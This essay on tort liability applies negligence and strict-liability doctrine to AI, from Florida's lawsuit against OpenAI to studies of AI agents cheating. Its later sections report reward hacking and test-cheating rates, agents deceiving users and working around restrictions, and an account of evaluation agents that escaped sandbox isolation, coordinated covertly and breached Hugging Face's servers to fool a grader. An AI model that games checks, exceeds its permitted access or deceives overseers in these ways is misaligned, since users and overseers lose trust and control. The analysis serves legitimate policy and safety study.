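*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care, and a finding of negligence is the closest the law comes to blaming the operator. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $1,000 barrier would prevent $5,000 of harm on average, a company that doesn't build it is negligent.

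American courts hold even careful defendants liable for harm caused by a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, a rule called *strict liability*. The standard example is blasting with explosives. Putting an activity in this category comes close to blaming the technology, because the decision doesn't depend on who was running it.

*Product defect* claims blame a particular product. One unit may have been made incorrectly, the whole design may be unsafe, or the product may lack a proper warning. Bexiga's unguarded press had an unsafe design, while the 1999 meat grinder case was about a missing warning. Lawyers usually class these claims as strict liability too, since the victim need not show that the maker was careless. But courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which is close to asking whether it was careless.

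A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as clean water. A government usually brings the claim, and the typical remedy is an order to end the nuisance. The order identifies a continuing harm and someone who contributed to it, but gives little indication of whether a better operator or a different technology would have avoided the harm.

None of these claims works well against a regulator. American law protects federal agencies from most lawsuits over their policy judgements, so a court can divide all the damages among private companies even if a regulator's failure helped cause the catastrophe.

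### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 520 of the second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous: the degree of risk, the likely size of the harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

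Section 20 of the third Restatement, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, reduces these to two conditions. The activity must pose a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be in common usage.

The first condition is *residual risk*, the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. Storing a chemical that could kill thousands of people does not meet this condition if ordinary care reliably keeps the chemical in its tank. Lewis & Clark Law School gives the example of a farmer who burns straw on his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires escape about one time in ten and can do substantial damage next door, so a more careful farmer would not make the neighbours safer.

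The words "all actors" make the condition harder to meet. If careful customers or hauliers could prevent nearly all the accidents, the remaining risk is low, even if the manufacturer can do little about them.

### The leaking tank car

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, two judges applied the same test to the same accident and disagreed. In January 1979 the chemical company Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and poisonous liquid used to make acrylic fibres, into a leased tank car in Louisiana. A week later, workers at Indiana Harbor Belt's rail yard near Chicago saw liquid pouring from the bottom of the car. Up to 4,000 gallons escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The small railroad spent $981,022.75 on the clean-up.

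The evidence of carelessness was strong. When workers broke Cyanamid's seal on the valve controls, they found the valve open and several nuts and bolts loose or missing. A pipe underneath had snapped at an old weld. Yet the railroad asked for judgment only on its strict liability claim, and the court granted it.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the trial judge, Moran (1987), explained that under strict liability it did not matter whose fault it was that a rail car leaked acrylonitrile. The issue would have been the same if a tornado had overturned the car. Moran therefore did not let the railroad define the activity as shipping acrylonitrile *in a defective car*. The activity had to be dangerous in its normal state. This seems right, since otherwise any operator's carelessness would count as a hazard of the technology.

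In 1990 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner that has become a standard text for American law students. Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reprints the opinion.

| Factor in section 520 | Moran, 1987 | Posner, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | Spills are fairly unlikely, but the possible harm makes the risk high | Negligible if the car is carefully maintained |
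| Size of the harm | Could explode, burn, or poison air, soil and water | Serious, but 52 of the 125 hazardous materials that railroads carry most rank as worse |
| Can care eliminate the risk? | No, since trains can derail despite the best care | Yes, as far as the evidence showed |
| Common usage | No, because very few companies ship it in bulk | Did not decide |
| Suits the location | No, because the yard was next to homes | Rail hubs are in cities, and detours can cause more accidents |
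| Value to the community | Little value to the towns at risk | Did not decide |

Posner's main argument was that the leak "was caused by carelessness", because acrylonitrile does not eat through a well-maintained valve. The careless party might have been Cyanamid, or the owner of the car, or the railroad that delivered it, or even Indiana Harbor Belt. Posner reasoned that if care can prevent such accidents, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to deter them.

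Posner contrasted the spill with a New York case from 1822, in which a balloonist accidentally landed in a vegetable garden and the crowd that rushed to help trampled the crop. Nobody at the time could steer a balloon precisely, so the only way to prevent such accidents was to fly somewhere else or less often. Posner also insisted that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, so the question was whether it was too dangerous to carry acrylonitrile through a city by rail.

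Moran had already answered part of this argument by arguing that careful shipments might still be too dangerous, even if care would have prevented this leak. The judges' underlying disagreement was about how often a well-maintained car spills its load. A leak from a badly maintained car is poor evidence of that rate, just as an accident under a poor operator is weak evidence against a technology. A count of spills from well-maintained cars would have been much more useful, but neither opinion gives one.

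In *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, Sykes (2007) considers Posner's result sensible but his reasoning incomplete. When the negligence claim went back to the trial court, the railroad again asked for judgment without a trial. This time the court refused, because Cyanamid had offered some evidence that vandals or debris on the track could have damaged the car. When several companies handle a dangerous thing in turn, a victim may be sure that one of them was careless but unable to prove which.

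Sykes also argues that a high residual risk isn't enough to justify strict liability, because victims can sometimes reduce the risk too. People who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid living beside a rail yard. Posner compared living there to building a house between the runways at O'Hare airport. So the case for strict liability is strongest where victims could have done little to reduce the risk, as with the owner of the vegetable garden.

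Bogus (2023) criticizes Posner's opinion more harshly in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History*. He argues that it has led courts to avoid classifying activities as abnormally dangerous, even commercial ones that impose high risks on others.

### Taking care and doing less

Posner's point about the balloonist comes from the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, who in 1980 distinguished how carefully someone does an activity from how much they do it, which he called their *activity level*. Drivers can take more care by checking their mirrors, or lower their activity level by driving fewer miles. Negligence law gives them little reason to drive less, because careful drivers do not pay for accidents, however much they drive.

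Suppose each run of an industrial process has a 10% chance of causing outsiders a loss of 1,000, and the firm can halve that chance by spending 10 on care. Without care, a run costs outsiders 100 on average. Care reduces that to 50 and costs the firm 10, for a total of 60, so it is worthwhile. But if a run is worth only 40 to the firm, it should not happen even with care.

Under negligence, the careful firm pays only the 10 and makes a profit of 30, so it goes ahead. After 100 runs it has made 3,000 and outsiders have lost about 5,000, but no court would call anyone's conduct careless. Under strict liability, the firm would expect to pay 60 for a run worth 40, so it would stop. It would still go ahead with a run worth 80, as it should.

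Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, adds that negligence law encourages only precautions that a court can check. A construction firm may keep using an old crane if it knows that nobody could prove it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm would have a reason to replace it anyway, because it would pay for any accident. The court would need to know only how much harm the crane had caused.

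On these grounds Shavell supports the requirement that an activity be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon. Under the second requirement, a court can hold a villager strictly liable for a dangerous activity if no one else does it, but not if half the village does, although each person creates the same danger and the total harm is far greater. Shavell found no other country with this rule. Posner defended it by arguing that people probably don't regard a very common activity as highly dangerous, and probably have ways of making it safer. That is not very convincing for driving, Posner's own example, since cars kill many pedestrians.

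### Why nuclear operators pay for everything

Nuclear law separates who pays from who was at fault. Under the main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is the only party liable to the victims of an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The operator must pay whether or not it was careless, with a few exceptions such as war, and must carry insurance. Many countries cap the operator's liability.

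The reasons are mostly practical. Victims know whom to sue and don't have to find out which of hundreds of suppliers made a mistake. Insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy instead of spreading it over every company involved. And in the 1950s American manufacturers did not want to supply reactors if a single failed part could bankrupt them.

Japan has a similar law, without a cap. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO was liable for all the damage, and with the government's financial support it has paid out more than 10 trillion yen. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, owed the victims nothing. A company with an excellent safety culture would have owed the same as TEPCO, so the payments are not evidence that TEPCO deserved the blame, though it may well have.

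A supplier that never pays for accidents has less reason to make its reactors safer. India, with Bhopal in mind, passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from the suppliers of defective equipment. American and French reactor makers held back from selling to India, and India removed the provision in 2025. Similarly, an operator whose liability is capped does not bear the full cost of running its plant, so Shavell's argument only partly applies to it.

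The United States reaches much the same result by making the operator's insurance cover anyone who might be liable. Since 1975, every reactor owner has also had to contribute if an accident at any American plant costs more than that plant's own insurance will pay. This requirement gave owners another reason to police one another through INPO.

### Florida's claims against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, some months before California's lawsuit, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has assisted mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted to it. Its ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Plaintiffs normally plead several theories at once, because they need to win on only one.

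Florida alleges that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn of its risks. For its defective design claim, the state relies on three tests, alleging that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have used a reasonable alternative design.

The alternative designs are the weakest part of Florida's design claim. One is a chatbot without the harmful features, which is more a goal than a design until someone shows how to build it. The Florida Attorney General also lists following the advice of OpenAI's own scientists on safety testing and not dissolving its safety teams. Those are ways to run a company, so this part of the claim is a complaint about the operator. In Bexiga's case, by contrast, an engineer could point to presses with two-button controls. If Florida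 can point to a rival chatbot that avoids these harms at a reasonable cost, its design claim will be much stronger. That would also suggest that the fault is in ChatGPT and not in chatbots generally.

Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is legally a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against another company, Character.AI, to proceed, but only where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the app expressed.

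### Should developing advanced AI count as abnormally dangerous?

None of Florida's counts treats AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts should treat development of the most advanced AI that way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he criticizes current law for requiring victims to prove negligence, which may be impossible if even careful developers don't know how to make their models reliably safe.

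Strict liability would not be enough for the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the firm in the earlier example had only 100 to lose. Each run would then cost it 15 on average with care and 10 without, so even under strict liability it would go ahead without taking care. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If that is right, the problem is greater for AI.

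Weil's solution is to charge developers earlier, by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI system does $1 million of damage, and the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so the developer would pay this on top of the $1 million. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), by February 2026 the plan also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

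This is an attractive way to make companies take near misses seriously, but the right payment depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the extra payment should be $1 million instead of $100 million, and a court would have almost no past cases to show which estimate was right. Existing law is also an obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 100 times the compensation.

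It is also uncertain whether AI development meets the conditions in section 20. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a developer of advanced AI, so it is hard to say how much risk would remain if a developer took it. A developer could use Posner's argument. If an AI agent escaped from a test because someone connected it to the internet by mistake, the company could say that ordinary care would have prevented the accident. Moran's reply would still apply, because one avoidable escape does not show that careful tests are safe.

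The common-usage condition is less of an obstacle. Moran counted the companies that shipped acrylonitrile in bulk, not the people who wore acrylic socks. By that measure, developing the most advanced AI models is uncommon because few companies do it, even though ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida alone. But section 20 covers only physical harm, so if an AI emptied people's bank accounts, they would probably need a different claim.

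Another objection is that strict liability can stop worthwhile activities. Suppose each run of the industrial process costs 60 in total and is worth 40 to the firm and 30 to people who don't pay for it. The run should happen because the total benefit is 70, but a firm that had to pay all the costs would stop. If AI brings large benefits that its developers can't charge for, making them pay for all the harm could lead to too little AI. Subsidies could correct this in theory, though legislators would have to know roughly how large those benefits are.

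Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly. Weil may be right about ordinary accidents, because developers know more about their models than regulators do, and strict liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. But when a catastrophe would cause more damage than anyone could pay for, it seems unwise to rely mainly on a court's estimate of how much worse an earlier accident could have been. A regulator would face the same uncertainty but could stop the activity beforehand.

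### The European Union's new product law

The European Union has instead extended its rules on defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also makes manufacturers responsible for defects that appear after the sale, for example through an update or because the system keeps learning, as long as the product remains under their control.

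Victims still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. Compensation covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

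Manufacturers can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. Where it remains, it may protect the developer and leave victims to bear the loss when an AI system does harm that no careful company could have foreseen, which is the situation strict liability is meant for.

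## Do AI incidents follow the technology or the developer?

After an accident, a regulator trying to prevent another has to choose whether to stop one company or all of them. American states have faced that choice with driverless cars at least twice, and both times they stopped only one company.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been heading. Uber had not programmed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator behind the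 wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause, and traced many of the other contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had assessed the risks of its tests inadequately, supervised its test drivers poorly, and done too little about their tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB also faulted Arizona for weak oversight.

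Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let other companies continue theirs. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent company, said he was confident that Waymo's cars would have handled the situation. His claim applies the substitution test with Waymo as the careful operator, though he had an obvious interest in the answer.

California faced a similar choice in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had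 misrepresented their safety. It also said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise denied this, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

California suspended only Cruise, which assumed that the problem was particular to that company. The state did not have to decide whether Cruise's managers or its software were at fault, because Cruise and its rivals each ran their own software. The assumption was safest for the misleading account of the crash, which only Cruise had given. It was riskier for the dragging, because pulling over after a collision is usually sensible and another company's software could have contained the same mistake. A rival's clean record would not have ruled that out unless one of its cars had also had a person underneath.

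Waymo kept driving in San Francisco, and its record suggests that California was right not to stop all driverless car companies. Waymo calculates that over its first 96 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2025, it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. The distance is too short to say much about deaths, since Americans drive about 80 million miles for each person killed.

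Waymo has had incidents too. In October 2025 the federal car safety regulator opened an investigation after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars, but the school district in Austin, Texas, said the cars had kept passing its buses after an update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. That month a Waymo also hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, which led to another federal investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

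The school bus incidents show why stopping one company can make sense even when its managers are careful. A human who passes a stopped school bus is only one bad driver, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it and not in other companies' cars.

### A habit that many models share

Developers of advanced AI also build what they run, but they train their models in broadly similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. If an automatic check awards the score, the model can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. If the training method is the cause, the problem should appear at every developer that uses that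 method.

So far, AI incidents have appeared wherever people have looked. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them the agent went beyond its task and deceived people to some degree, and in five its deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

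These cases show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. METR chose 18 of them from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, counted cheating attempts more systematically. It gave models hacking exercises with fixed rules and used another AI model to flag attempts to break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI infers that cheating depends a good deal on the details of training, not just on ability.

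Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

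Vaid found that all five OpenAI models tested and two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, cheated more often with one accepted cheat in view. For gpt-4.1 the rate went up from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%. But the sixth commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view.

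The weakness is therefore common but not inevitable. Vaid's results don't establish that Anthropic has solved the problem, because Vaid tested only one of its models. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues with the opposite ranking, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are also useful because they vary how people run a model while the model stays the same. About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Agents with no past work to copy cheated in 4 of 68 cases. When Vaid told such agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, they cheated in 30 of 68.

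Other parts of the setup also affected how often agents cheated. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning, only 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted, but 82% copied one that the system had already approved. So the same model can be mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on how a company sets up its team of agents. A developer that wants credit for an honest model should therefore describe how it set up the test.

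### Large gaps, even inside one company

Models trained in similar ways cheat at very different rates, so training methods are not the whole explanation. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

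A separate test by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, also found large gaps. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments with an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contained the coordinates. Finding the file did not count as cheating, but trying to read or use it did. The table compares some of the results.

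| Developer | Gray Swan, December 2026 | CheatBench, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | GPT-6 Astra 47%; GPT-6 Sol 72% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 11%; Claude Fable 5.1 46% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 75% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Grok 4.7 78% |

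Google's results are the hardest to fit into a ranking of developers. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 percentage points apart, which is more than the gap between Neon and xAI's Grok 4.7. Google would look like one of the most careless developers if only Flash were tested, but fairly careful if only Neon were. Google may have improved its training between the two generations, or it may have put less effort into making Flash behave, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

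CheatBench shows the same thing on a smaller scale. The two Claude models differ by 35 points and the two GPT-6 models by 25. The Claude models average 31 points lower than the GPT-6 models, so the difference between the companies is about as large as the differences within them.

OpenAI's scores look much better in the later test, and the company may have removed most of the problem in two months, but the two tests used different models and different tasks. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of tedious arithmetic done without code and in none of the software repair tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of a task preparing documents for clients, but in only 2% of board games. A business that uses agents to fix software and one that uses them to write reports could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which developer to trust.

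The wording of a task also affects how often AI agents cheat. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that it asked agents to show their ability against other players instead of telling them to beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating as well, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them.

Gray Swan's ranking is less reliable for small gaps between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The score is an average over the scenarios, so always cheating in one of them adds 4 percentage points. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is smaller than that, so it could come from a single scenario. It would take at least 14 scenarios to produce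 the gap between Google's two models.

What counts as cheating is also debatable. In one example that Faisal describes, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This looks more like carelessness than fraud. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means that outsiders can't judge the doubtful cases.

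Gray Swan isn't a disinterested judge either. Its *Latest News* advertises that Anthropic and OpenAI use its platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. The company says it funds its public tests independently and controls the findings. CheatBench gives some support to Gray Swan's results, because it also put Claude Opus 5.5 far ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. But it did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so it provides no support for OpenAI's first place.

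### Why the incident records don't help much

Researchers can test every model on the same task, but tests can't show how often things go wrong in real use. Measuring that requires incident records. Driverless cars have useful ones because their developers have to report crashes, and a mile is roughly the same unit for all of them. AI developers have no equivalent reporting requirement or common unit of use.

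METR's 44 cases show how hard it is to compare developers without common reporting rules. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google or Meta. Anthropic probably accounts for the most cases because it had published more, not because its models behaved worse. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which could redact information about themselves and could have left the project without anyone disclosing it.

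Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published more since then. According to Fortune, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. The models it used in those months may have been unusually bad, or it may just have searched those months most thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic took two months to find and report it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal tests.

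Comparing the lengths of these lists would be misleading, because some developers' agents may run far more often than others'. In an invented example, one developer has 19 incidents in 100 million agent runs and another has five in 10 million. The second has fewer incidents but more than twice the rate. Adjusting for the number of runs would still not make the comparison fair, because an agent that spends a day testing a network's defences has many more chances to do damage than one that spends a minute on a spreadsheet.

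Detection methods also differ. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old test logs for cheating and warned that its figures show what its current tool detected, not how any model behaves. AISI likewise treats its counts as lower bounds. Better detection, like more honest reporting, can therefore make a developer look worse.

Developers also usually replace a model before it has a long enough record to judge. Gray Swan's list of newest reports includes two models from Google and two from OpenAI, all dated within one week in November. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the CheatBench results in September, and Gray Swan was ranking Fable 5.2 by December.

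There are also very few leading developers. Even with perfect incident records, we would be comparing only half a dozen companies, which differ in size, staff, customers and computing power as well as in how careful they are. If the two with the most safety researchers had the fewest incidents, we still couldn't be sure that the researchers were the reason.

### What would separate the explanations

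Comparing models reveals only how they differ, so an effect common to all current training methods is the hardest to see. Researchers can find it by training the same model twice and changing one ingredient. Anthropic has done this on a small scale, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. This wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the training instructions presented cheating as allowed, and got worse when they strictly warned against cheating.

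That experiment is evidence for both sides. The danger came from a standard training method, but a choice that any developer could make changed how bad the result was. The method and the developer's choice interact, in the sense used for the invented plant.

METR wants similar experiments after serious incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside investigators would need to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see what changes. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would be worth the time, because a developer that blames "the technology" could then point to the part of its training that caused the behaviour, and other developers could check whether their own training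 includes it.

Comparing newer models with older ones is easier. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity to cheat. If that holds across developers, a recent change they have all made is probably making models cheat more.

To find a developer effect, testers would need to give several models from each company the same tasks, tools and instructions. They should then check whether each company's next model resembles its previous ones more than it resembles its rivals' models, as it should if care at a company makes a lasting difference. Google's scores so far do not show this pattern, and neither do Anthropic's in CheatBench. The best evidence for a developer effect is that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, but this is one test at one moment. A regulator that suspended a single AI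 developer today, on the assumption that its rivals were safer, would have less evidence than California had with Cruise.

The operator's effect on incident rates should be the easiest to measure. Many businesses run the same Claude or GPT model, each with its own instructions, permissions and monitoring. Comparing their incident rates would hold the technology fixed, much as comparing the two Lion Air flights did, but with thousands of operators instead of two crews. The businesses would have to record incidents the same way and let someone pool the results. Airlines agreed to do this in the 1990s, but their records did not contain customers' confidential work, as these businesses' records might.

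## What caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Even reliable incident rates would not explain why a particular incident happened. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is a useful case because OpenAI and outside investigators have both published long accounts of it. OpenAI, the investigators, and California agree on most of the events and disagree mainly about which to call the cause.

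### The attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, each AI agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

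OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a more restricted form.

On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service. The fullest account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used this service as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also reached the internet, where they found exposed Hugging Face login credentials.

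About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July most of the leading agents suddenly stopped running, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

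The attack was unnecessary even as a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they had read that a grader would check how they obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the text.

### The warnings

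Agents had started leaving each other notes in the same internal service in May, while OpenAI was training them. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. Agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, but OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

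The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response had not known about the message board or understood its significance.

These facts are probably reliable because they come from OpenAI and count against it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, mentions what the team saw in late May but leaves out the alert of 27 June, which staff investigated before letting the test continue. Someone who read only that account might think OpenAI had only overlooked some early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more accurately reports that the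 company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

The June alert resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, because in both cases much the same thing had already gone wrong without causing a disaster. The operators at Three Mile Island had never heard about the Davis-Besse incident, whereas OpenAI's warning came from its own systems, less than two weeks before the attack began.

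### Three accounts of the cause

| Account by | Explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training had strengthened bad habits, safeguards were missing, and staff did not act on early signals | Its own logs, training records and later experiments |
| California | The company's culture put growth ahead of safety, so the attack was foreseeable | OpenAI's disclosures and outside reporting |
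| METR and Redwood | The agents mostly wanted clues about how the test was scored, and went ahead although many knew this was out of bounds | The agents' messages and written reasoning |

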